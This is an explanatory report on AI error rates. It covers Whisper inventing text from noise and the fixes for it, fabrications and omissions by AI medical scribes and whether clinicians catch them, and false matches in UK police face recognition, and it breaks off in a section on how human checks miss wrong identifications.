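The share of non-speech inputs for which a model produces text varies widely between studies, even for the same model. According to Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such inputs in a 2025 study by Barański and colleagues. Aparin and colleagues report 86.9% for the same model. The table shows more results for large-v3.

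| Test audio | Aparin and colleagues | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Zolkepli |
|---|---|---|---|
| City noises (UrbanSound8K) | 95–96% | 76% | – |
| Mixed sounds, speech removed (FSD50K) | 74% | 21% | 90% |
| Environmental sounds (ESC-50) | – | 44% | – |
| Music | – | – | 97% |
| Room tone | – | – | 62% |

Within each column, music and street noise trigger far more text than an empty room, perhaps because their rhythms and changes in pitch resemble those of speech.

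The differences between columns probably come mostly from the counting rules. Zolkepli counts every clip for which the model writes words. Aparin and colleagues count only clips that get past Whisper's two-part safeguard. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala discard text whenever the no-speech probability exceeds 0.6, without requiring the second condition, so they discard more text than the full safeguard would. The pooled test set contains some clips with human voices, so the 86.9% may include correct transcripts, but removing those clips from the FSD50K collection lowered its rate only from 75.0% to 73.6%.

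None of these figures is the rate a user would see, because most recordings that people transcribe are largely speech. Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from each of seven collections for endless repetition or for words where a voice detector found no speech. These failures appeared in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips with plenty of background noise. The rate was 2.9% for recordings of meetings and 0.01% for carefully read speech. GigaSpeech also uses YouTube, along with podcasts, but its rate was only 0.4% because its makers had cut the clips to the parts where someone talks. A recorder left on for a whole medical appointment picks up typing, footsteps and long pauses, so a test on trimmed speech will underestimate the problem there.

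Newer systems hallucinate too. For *Whisper-Aware LLM* (the title refers to whispered speech), Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 difficult clips of noise and barely audible speech. Three recent systems wrote text on 25% to 29% of the clips with nothing to transcribe. One of them was Qwen3-ASR, a version of which had the lowest word error rate in Ginjala and colleagues' comparison of accents. Xu and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, trained their own model to estimate how reliable the sound is before transcribing it, and that model wrote text on 4.5% of the same clips. Because they also chose the test clips, somebody else should repeat the comparison.

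### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to keep non-speech away from the decoder. A voice detector, a small separate model, marks the stretches that contain speech, and the software sends only those to Whisper. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested a package called WhisperX that works this way. It cut the share of non-speech clips that produced text from 47% to 5%, averaged over three collections. It also lowered the word error rate on audiobooks and rejected none of the spoken clips. But the detector may cut out a faint voice or let through a noise that sounds like one. Audiobook readers speak up, so this test would hardly show whether it misses faint voices.

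Blocking a list of commonly invented phrases works less well. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala drew up such a list from one collection, and it reduced the rate of invented text on city noises only from 76.1% to 75.4%. A blocklist also deletes "thank you" when somebody says it.

Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, while it runs. Aparin and colleagues passed the activations of Whisper's encoder through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks them into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They identified the ten features that best predicted whether a noise would get past Whisper's safeguard, then shifted those features toward values that predicted it would not. Doing this at two layers of the encoder cut the rate from 86.9% to 27.3%.

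They understate the loss of accuracy by calling it small. On clean audiobooks the word error rate rose from 2.1% to 3.7%, and on harder ones from 4.0% to 7.6%. On a Chinese test, the share of wrong characters rose from 9% to 60%, probably in part because the autoencoder had not been trained on Chinese. Steering only the last layer achieved almost as much, 29.0%, and reduced accuracy in English much less, but the Chinese output was still unusable.

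Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala instead edit the decoder's activations. They find the directions in which activations differ between noises that produce text and noises that do not, and subtract the component along those directions when Whisper detects signs of no speech. This lowered the average rate to 4%, slightly better than WhisperX, but it made Whisper reject 2.9% of clean spoken clips as silence.

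Fine-tuning, or further training, changes the model itself. Mesolitica, a Malaysian developer, trained Whisper's turbo version on Malay speech and noise clips whose correct transcript is empty. In Zolkepli's tests, the new model wrote words for 9% of non-speech sounds, compared with 81% for the original. But it also wrote nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech, and it recovered only 41% of short spoken phrases, down from 68%.

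Zolkepli concludes that the model had learned to write less rather than to recognize silence. That is plausible, but the focus on Malay may have caused some of the damage. In a separate experiment, Zolkepli fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on noise, using training material that included examples of repetition. Recovery of spoken phrases fell again, but no version deleted more than 0.6% of the repeated speech.

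The same experiment tested a way around the tradeoff. Zolkepli compiled 40,891 phrases that speech models tend to invent, generated synthetic speech for those that occurred more than once, and added 22,845 of these clips to the training data. This taught the model to transcribe "thank you for watching" when a voice says it and to leave it out when there is only noise. Zolkepli compared 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they included the clips. The model trained with the clips produced words for less of the voice-free audio in 31 pairs and transcribed more of the spoken phrases in 32.

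The best version wrote words on 2.4% of silent clips, down from 61.9%, and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases, up from 69.8%. There were only 42 silent clips, so 2.4% is a single clip. It still wrote words 47.8% of the time on real voice-free recordings. Its 4.1% word error rate on audiobooks is also just above 4.0%, Zolkepli's limit for a releasable model.

| Remedy for Whisper large-v3 | Non-speech clips with text | Word error rate, clean audiobooks | Other cost |
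|---|---|---|---|
| Voice detection | 47% → 5% | 4.1% → 2.7% | A second model to run |
| Editing the decoder's activations | 47% → 4% | 4.1% → 6.2% | Rejects 2.9% of clean speech clips |
| Steering the encoder, two layers | 87% → 27% | 2.1% → 3.7% | Wrong characters in Chinese: 9% → 60% |
| Fine-tuning with noise and spoken phrases | 99.9% → 48% | 3.5% → 4.1% | Wrong characters across 58 languages: 31% → 40% |

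The rows come from different tests, so only the change within each row means much. Voice detection still looks like the best first step, because it removes most of the invented text without making the transcription of real speech less accurate. It also works with server software that lacks Whisper's built-in safeguard, and Zolkepli says such software is common in commercial use. Fine-tuning is worth adding where a lot of noise gets past the detector.

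### What medical scribes get wrong

An AI medical scribe transcribes a consultation and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a clinical note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. Summarizing can introduce new errors even when the transcript is perfect. For example, the language model can leave out an allergy or record a planned blood test as a completed one.

The most detailed count so far is *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026), which ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, labelled A, B and C. In 57 British consultations, real clinicians saw actors. Another 45 were American and came from a public research collection, and the researchers wrote the other 40. The scribes produced 565 notes.

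AI models did most of the checking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times, looking for a particular kind of error on each of the first 11 passes and for any other errors on the last. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each of those with the full transcript, under instructions to reject it if they could defensibly do so. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all the notes. Several findings often describe the same mistake, and the researchers estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors.

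| Kind of failure | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 33 | Ibuprofen became nifedipine, a blood pressure drug |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A patient with an inaudible name became "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, but the note had only the advice |
| Invented calendar dates | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" became 9 August 2026 |
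| Examinations that never took place | 42 | 10 | A telephone call produced examination findings |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A heart tracing still to be booked appeared as performed |

These are the six largest of 17 groups. The examinations are the most striking, because nobody can examine a patient by telephone. On one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and scribe C still wrote an examination section describing the rash. In another case, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and scribe B recorded an allergy to aspirin. Such a note could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

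One error did not fit any of the published categories. A clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but two of the products recorded that the thumb splint had been applied.

The three products had failures in 21%, 40% and 42% of their notes. These figures are not a fair ranking, because scribe A received written transcripts while the other two received audio. None of them had a patient record, which in a hospital would often supply the name, sex and date. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the overall share to 24.8%. The overall share also depends on the mix of consultations, since 43% of notes from the British role-plays had failures, compared with 18% or less for the scenarios the researchers wrote.

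One author, a doctor, checked 21 of the findings and upheld 20, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. Nobody wrote notes by hand for the same consultations, so the census can't show whether AI scribes do worse than doctors. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes.

Fox's contact address is at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI software and so benefits when buyers worry about untested scribes. The census covers none of its authors' own products, and they have released their prompts, verdicts and evidence.

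### How one instruction changed the count

Fox and colleagues then measured how much their result depended on the reviewer. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 proposed errors, using the same evidence and settings and changing only the instruction. The strict instruction was to reject a finding if doing so was at all defensible. The lenient one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note entered the record, however minor.

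| Instruction | Proposed errors verified | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

So errors could be reported in one in four of the same notes or in nearly all of them. Changing the model also had an effect, but a smaller one. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 alone verified 17.8% of the proposed errors and flagged 54.8% of the notes.

Neither instruction gives the true rate, but the clinicians' judgement was closer to the lenient one. The researchers had added to the two clinicians' samples 13 errors that the strict panel had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians considered all 13 genuine. The panel may have been too harsh, or people may tend to agree when asked to confirm an error, but 13 items are too few to tell which.

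The reviewer's standard also affects which kinds of error seem common. In the census, omissions made up 23% of the verified findings. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025), which used medical residents as reviewers, reports omission shares of 83% for one commercial scribe and 54% for another. Fox and colleagues' strict panel verified 24.6% of proposed fabrications but 6.1% of proposed omissions. A reviewer can check a fabricated fact against the transcript, but must judge what the note should have contained before calling something an omission.

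A hospital that asks a vendor for an error rate should therefore also ask who counted the errors and under what instructions. It could repeat the count on its own consultations. Model calls for all 565 notes cost about $530.

### Ontario's approved scribes

Few buyers have tested AI scribes as thoroughly as Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency. It sent every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with what the speakers had said. The agency approved 20 vendors for doctors and clinics to buy from. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published in May, describes what the medical professionals found.

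Nine of the 20 approved systems fabricated information. Some notes included therapy referrals or blood test orders that nobody had mentioned, and others included the phrase "no masses found" when the recording contained nothing about masses. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

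These vendors won approval anyway because accuracy hardly counted. It was worth 20 of the 530 points, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a vendor could get zero for it and still reach the 371 points required.

The errors occurred in a purchasing test, not in real patients' records, and two recordings are too few to estimate how often each system fails. But the test conditions favored the vendors, who produced the notes out of the evaluators' sight and could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. They did have to sign a statement that they had not edited the notes. Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum scores in future purchases of AI systems, but it rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight.

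### Does the doctor's signature catch the mistakes?

Vendors and regulators rely on the doctor to find the scribe's errors. In April 2025, according to the Auditor General of Ontario, NHS England told health organisations to use only scribes registered as medical devices. By 2026, according to Fox and colleagues, the British regulator did not consider a scribe a medical device if it summarised a consultation for a clinician to review. That position depends on clinicians catching the errors when they review the summary.

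To test this, researchers would have to count the errors in the drafts and then the errors left in the signed notes. None of the scribe studies described here did the second count. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) comes closest. It describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024, in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts. They reported hallucinations in 11.5% of the assessed drafts and omissions in 18%. They also found that 5.3% had an error that could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it.

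Doctors can therefore find errors when asked to look, but their everyday editing is harder to interpret. Among 960 notes with editing data, doctors left 14.9% exactly as the scribe wrote them. They may not have been careless, since about two-thirds of the assessed drafts had no errors to correct. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across doctors. Some of that variation must be personal style, and some may be because certain doctors read less closely than others.

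Even careful review would leave many errors. If 5.3% of all 7,545 drafts, or about 400, contained a potentially serious error, doctors who caught nine out of ten would still sign about 40 flawed drafts.

Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch. Biro argues that a doctor can recognize a wrong statement on the page, but has to remember the conversation to notice that something is missing, which gets harder after several more patients. The study did not measure this, but it did show that errors were common in drafts. Residents who had just read the scripts aloud found at least one error in 31 of 44 notes.

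AI scribes can copy an interpreter's mistakes into a doctor's notes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) staged consultations between Spanish-speaking patients and English-speaking clinicians in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes. Two scribes repeated 55% and 60% of them. When a patient's throat itched and the interpreter said it was burning, both scribes wrote "burning". A doctor who speaks no Spanish would have understood only the interpreter's version, and so would sign the note without noticing the error.

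Ontario did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had checked a note. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended such a step, and Supply Ontario promised to study whether it is feasible. The step would record which doctors said they had checked which notes, but a doctor in a hurry could still tick the box without reading the note.

So far, software can help only a little. In a companion study that Fox and colleagues summarize, AI reviewers were good at spotting added or altered content but close to chance at spotting omissions. The best method caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean notes.

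To test directly whether doctors catch errors before they sign, researchers could plant known errors in draft notes, give the notes to doctors at the end of an ordinary clinic, and count how many errors remain. Fox and colleagues call such a study the obvious next step. In the meantime, they suggest that doctors read some parts of a note more closely than others, starting with allergies, drugs and doses. Doctors should also check that every examination, test and prescription in the note really happened, and that the note includes the diagnosis they gave the patient.

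## How face recognition picks the wrong person

Face recognition software compares face images and returns a similarity score. If a police officer searches a database for someone who isn't in it, the software may still return the people who look most like them, much as a speech system usually writes its best guess when it can't make out a phrase. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells such software, quotes police inspectors' figures for the UK. Police there ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, whether right or wrong.

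### From a photograph to a list of candidates

The software first finds the face in the picture and crops it, and this step can fail. In the tests for the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which examined the software British police use, staff had to recheck 28 photographs by hand. In some, the software had not found the eyes, and in others a small face in the background had caused a false match.

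A neural network then turns the cropped face into a template, a list of numbers, often several hundred. Developers train the network on pairs of photographs, adjusting it to make the two templates more alike if the photographs show the same person and less alike if they show different people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains that the network learns general properties of faces this way, so it can also compare people who were not in the training photographs. But if those photographs included few people from some group, the network may be poor at telling members of that group apart.

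A common way to compare two templates *a* and *b* is to scale each to length 1 and add up the products of their corresponding numbers:

score = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ.

Two identical templates score 1. If templates had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) would score 0.6.

The software treats any score above the threshold as a match. A phone needs only one comparison to decide whether to unlock. A police search repeats the comparison for every face in the database, sorts the results and shows an operator the highest-scoring candidates. The police can cap the length of the list, set a threshold or do both. Without a threshold, the list is never empty, so a search for somebody who isn't in the database returns only wrong people.

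### One-to-one checks and database searches

Phone unlocking and airport gates that compare a traveller with their passport photograph both use one-to-one checks, in which the software tests whether the user is who they claim to be. A database search starts without a claimed identity, and the software looks for a match among many people. Testers use different error rates for these two tasks.

| | Wrong person accepted | Right person missed |
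|---|---|---|
| One-to-one check | False match rate: share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold | False non-match rate: share of comparisons of one person with themselves that score below it |
| Database search | False positive identification rate: share of searches for people who are not in the database that nevertheless return a match | Miss rate: share of searches for people who are in the database that fail to return them |

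Raising the threshold lowers the error rates in the middle column and increases those on the right.

Who is harmed by an error also depends on how the system is used. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner has to enter a passcode, and if it accepts a stranger, the owner's messages are exposed. A false match in a police search affects someone whose photograph was already in the database and who may never have been near the crime.

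### What "93% match" means

Some products show the similarity score as a percentage, which can lead users to read "93% match" as a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person. The score only measures how alike the two templates are, on a scale the developer chose. If the developer squared every score, 0.93 would become 0.86, but the candidates would stay in the same order, and the results would be the same if the threshold were squared too.

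Face recognition scores are not probabilities, which is more obvious on some scales than others. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), photographs of the same person scored between 3,981 and 18,922. The test set included a pair of identical twins, whose photographs scored as high against each other as two photographs of one person usually do.

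The chance that a match is right also depends on things neither picture shows, such as how often the people police search for are in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, the software in the British police test found 99% of the people who were in the database and returned a false match for 2.7% of those who were not. If half of all searches are for people in the database, about 97% of the searches that return a match will include the right person. If only one search in twenty is for someone in the database, the figure falls to about 66%. Most of a detector's alerts can be wrong for the same reason when few wanted people walk past it.

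In a test by the American Civil Liberties Union, Amazon's Rekognition software matched 28 members of Congress to police photographs of other people at its default threshold of 80%, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for police work, and that the choice of police photographs may have skewed the results. Both points are reasonable, but a user who kept the default setting and read 80% as the probability that a match was correct would have expected most of the 28 matches to be right.

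### How database size multiplies the error

Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people with probability *f*. The chance that a comparison with one stranger gives no false match is 1 − *f*. For *N* strangers the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *f*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ.

When *Nf* is small, this is close to *Nf*, so doubling the database roughly doubles the error. The table uses a false match rate of one in a million, which would be excellent for unlocking a phone.

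| Faces in the database | Chance of at least one false match | Average number of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.000001 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 180,000 | 16% | 0.18 |
| 1.6 million | 80% | 1.6 |
| 19 million | Over 99.99% | 19 |

The last row is for a database the size of the UK police's. To keep the chance of a false match there at 1%, the software could make no more than one false match in about 1.9 billion comparisons.

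The formula assumes that every comparison has the same chance of a false match and that the comparisons are independent, but neither assumption is quite true. Siblings and other look-alikes are much more likely to be falsely matched than two random strangers. Police databases also contain several photographs of people arrested more than once, and someone who resembles one photograph of a person will probably resemble the others.

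False matches therefore bunch together. In a database of a million faces, an average false match rate of one in a million gives each search a 63% chance of at least one false match if they are spread evenly. If all the false matches instead involve a tenth of the people searched for, at a rate of ten in a million, only about 10% of searches will return any. But nearly every search for someone in that tenth will return at least one false match, and the average will be about ten.

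False matches also cluster within demographic groups. The National Physical Laboratory found that most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the search photograph. For a young Black woman, the risk of a false match therefore depends mostly on how many other young Black women are in the database and on her false match rate against them, which can be far above the average.

### The NIST results

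The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of face recognition. It uses large, non-public collections of photographs, so developers cannot easily tune their software to them. Companies take part voluntarily. The Federation of American Scientists summarises results up to March 2026. Each row in the table gives the best system's result, with the threshold set to produce the false match rate in the second column.

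| Task | False matches | Right person missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two high-quality portraits (January 2025) | 1 in 33,000 comparisons | 1 in 770 |
| Two police mugshots (March 2026) | 1 in 1 million comparisons | 1 in 500 |
| A mugshot against 1.6 million mugshots (2025) | 1 in about 300 searches | 1 in 2,000 |

In the last row, one false match per 300 searches of 1.6 million faces works out, by the formula, to about one per 500 million comparisons. The error rate on this task fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025.

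Poorer pictures undo much of this progress. The system that did best on mugshots missed the right person about one time in 500 on those pictures, but about one time in 30 when it matched photographs from a kiosk against visa photographs. The people at the kiosk were cooperating, but the angle and lighting varied. A surveillance camera may record a small, blurred face under a hood, and researchers have no large collection of such pictures with known identities to measure the error rate.

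A bad photograph can cause wrong matches as well as misses. It mostly lowers the right person's score, and once that score falls into the range where strangers score, strangers can rank higher on the list. An investigator who gets no candidates may also lower the threshold or ask for a longer list, and most of the additional faces will be wrong.

NIST also compares error rates between groups, using country of origin as a stand-in for race. The rate of misses varies little, but the false match rate varies a lot. Among the ten best systems, the false match rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35. The gap is widest between West African women over 65 and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. With the top system of March 2025, the women's false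 match rate was about one in 50, 358 times the men's.

Ratios like 358 are unreliable because they divide one small number by another, and there are fewer photographs of narrowly defined groups. Cameras also differ between countries, and when an official files a photograph under the wrong name, a correct match can be counted as a false one. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation privately that the racial gap is a factor of about 1.5 in practice, but that is the company's own estimate. The gap in NIST's averages is too wide for these data problems to explain easily. Some developers have narrowed it considerably in successive versions of their software while others have widened it, so part of it must be within their control.

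### The UK police database

British police have been able to search the Police National Database by face since 2013. It now holds about 19 million custody photographs, and Cognitec supplies the software. After an upgrade in 2021, Home Office tests found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men.

The National Physical Laboratory then ran a more thorough test. It photographed 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, and assembled a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It made 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photographs were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photographs were not. With no threshold, the right person came first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The table shows the effect of a threshold. All columns except the second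 give the false positive identification rate.

| Threshold | Right person found | Everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

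At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black subjects was more than 100 times the rate for white subjects. The exact ratio means little because the white rate is probably based on a single volunteer, but the difference is much too large to be chance. The rate for Black men was 0.4%, so nearly all the false positives among Black subjects involved women. At 0.70, the ratio is about four, but far more people in every group get a false match.

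A strict threshold creates a different disparity. At 0.90 the software made no false matches, but it missed 13% of the Black volunteers in the database, 9% of the white volunteers and 2% of the Asian volunteers.

Older volunteers were falsely matched less often than younger ones, the opposite of what NIST found. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.1% for volunteers over 41 and 5.2% for those in their twenties. One likely reason is that only a quarter of the photographs in the database showed people over 40, so older volunteers had fewer people of a similar age to be confused with.

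Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, citing internal documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The change also reduced the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting too few leads, and the council reversed the order a month later.

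The forces' complaint had some basis. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only 7% of the correct matches, but those photographs were in focus and mostly showed the face from the front. Correct matches from blurred security camera images score lower, so a strict threshold would remove many more of them. It would also remove false leads, and the fall from 56% to 14% does not distinguish lost matches from removed false leads.

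The Home Office published the test on 4 December 2025. Its *Summary* (2025) conceded that the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", but said that search results are intelligence rather than evidence, that a trained operator and an investigating officer both review every match, and that police had reissued their guidance. The Home Office had also bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias until the week before. The police and crime commissioners' association knew of no individual case of harm but attributed this to luck, according to DIGIT, a technology news site.

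The phrase "a limited set of circumstances" understates the problem. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the police use, but according to the Home Office's summary, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's setting. In the laboratory's table, the software reached that rate only at a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

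The real database is also about 100 times the size of the one in the test. If false matches were independent, a false positive rate of 2.7% with 180,000 faces would grow to 94% with 19 million. The true figure is probably lower, because false matches cluster and blurred search photographs tend to score low against everyone. Even so, the rates in the table almost certainly understate how often a search of the full database returns a wrong person.

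Who ends up on the lists depends on both the software and whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results as if the search photographs had the same mix of people as arrests in England and Wales, with a threshold of 0.70. White men would then make up 69% of the people searched for but 29% of the wrong people at the top of the list. For Asian men, the figures would be 7% and 27%. Some of that difference arises because the test database, unlike the real one, had as many Asian men as white men.

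In November 2026, after the announcement, the inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s account. They also found that users had uploaded photographs that were blurred or showed several faces.

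### The replacement algorithm

The new algorithm comes from the French company Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers. The laboratory left out comparisons between the identical twins. In the remaining comparisons, the highest score for two different people was 3,051, and the lowest for the same person was 3,981. At any threshold between those scores, the software found everyone who was in the database and made no false matches, so there was no difference between groups.

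The differences returned at lower thresholds but were smaller. The table compares the two algorithms at settings with similar overall false positive rates.

| | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Right person found | 99.0% | 100% |
| False positives, everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |

At this setting, none of the differences for Idemia was statistically significant. Black women still had the highest rate, and the test included only 60 of them, so it could easily miss a moderate gap.

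A perfect score on 401 well-photographed people does not guarantee one on the national database. In the test, lowering the false positive rate from 10% to 1% required raising the threshold by about 480 points. If a database 100 times larger produces roughly 100 times as many false matches, the police would need to raise the threshold by about 960 points to compensate, slightly more than the 930-point gap between the scores of strangers and genuine matches. This rough extrapolation suggests that some errors will return at full scale even with good photographs. Poor photographs would also lower the genuine scores. In the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of this test, officials promised to base the settings on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and to monitor the new service in use.

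### London's live cameras

London's Metropolitan Police also uses face recognition on the street. A camera, often on a van, scans passers-by, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police or the courts want to find. POST, the British parliament's science office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts (99.5%) in 2024–25 were true. The 10 false alerts came from more than three million faces, a false positive rate of 0.0003%.

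These figures and the test of the police database can both be right, because the two systems differ in almost every respect.

| | Police database search | London's live cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Cognitec | NEC NeoFace |
| Picture | Security cameras, phones, doorbells, social media | A police camera at a chosen spot |
| Compared with | About 19 million photographs | About 16,800 photographs |
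| Threshold | Secret, probably 0.80 or lower | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Result | A list for an operator to examine | An alert to officers nearby |

London's threshold cannot be compared with the other one, though it looks more lenient, because the two companies use different scales. The size of the list matters more. The watchlist figure is from the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of each day's results. If the lists were about as long in 2024–25, the cameras made one false match in roughly 5 billion comparisons. By the database formula, the same software with the same picture quality would return a false match in about one of every 260 searches of 19 million faces. That would be a very good result, but it is more than 1,000 times the rate per face scanned on the street.

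The headline figures also measure different things. The 99.5% is the share of alerts that were right, which depends partly on how many wanted people walk past. The laboratory's 5.5% is the share of searches for Black volunteers who were not in the database that still returned somebody. Neither of London's figures includes wanted people the cameras missed. In a 2023 test of the same software, the laboratory found an 89% chance that it would recognise a person on the watchlist, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

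In that test, the risk of a false match was no more than one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. At that rate, three million passers-by could trigger up to 500 false alerts, but the police recorded only 10. The stricter threshold of 0.64, which the police were using by January 2026, may partly explain the difference. The police also count the false alerts themselves. Their log has a column for true alerts that nobody confirmed, and these count as correct in the published false alert rate.

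Eight of the 10 people whom the cameras wrongly flagged were Black, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, and a fair comparison would need to account for how many Black people walked past the cameras and how many were on the watchlists. The police should be able to estimate both numbers, and eight out of ten is a good reason to do so. In the 2023 test, the differences between groups were not statistically significant at some settings, but this doesn't show that there were no differences.

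Other trials of live cameras have had similarly few false alerts. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that railway police in London scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one false match, but made no arrests directly from the technology. According to Bot Mutiny, police in Western Australia counted nine incorrect alerts among 1.38 million faces, though a civil liberties group disputes how they calculated the error rate.

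### What reduces wrong matches

The easiest way to reduce misidentifications is to reject bad photographs before the search. Software can refuse a picture that is too blurry, has too few pixels between the eyes, or shows more than one face. Police would lose some leads, mostly unreliable ones.

Searching fewer faces also helps. By the formula, narrowing 19 million photographs to 190,000, for example by including only people from one region, cuts false matches about a hundredfold, but the search will miss a suspect from anywhere else. Filtering by sex or age helps less than the formula predicts, because most of the false candidates already belong to the same group as the person being searched for.

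Newer software is the main remedy for differences between groups. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the police database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's product when the current version was 5.9. Cognitec says its later versions are more accurate and much less biased. Any new version needs a new threshold, which the police should choose by testing the software on a database of realistic size with the kind of photographs they submit.

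Essex Police paused its live cameras after finding possible accuracy and bias problems, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). British police forces have so far largely made such decisions themselves, with no law written for face recognition. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, the government said it intends to introduce one, and to create an independent body that can monitor the police and enforce standards.

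## Why human checks let wrong identifications through

Most police forces that use face recognition tell their officers to treat a match as a lead and to confirm it before arresting anyone. Under the rule in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, matches are "strictly investigative leads". Police in England and Wales have similar guidance, as the solicitor Iain Gould notes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*.

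Police have still arrested the wrong people after false matches. Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, describes two ways this happens. Some officers ignore the warning and treat the match as an identification. Others look for confirmation in a way that repeats the software's mistake. Wessler is a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents some of the people arrested and wants to ban police use of face recognition.

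### How one mistake becomes two pieces of evidence

If the culprit isn't in the database, the software may put an innocent look-alike at the top of its list. An officer who sees a high score, such as "93% match", may mistake it for the chance that the look-alike is guilty. The officer then compares the two faces and finds them similar, but this adds little evidence because the software selected the look-alike for that similarity.

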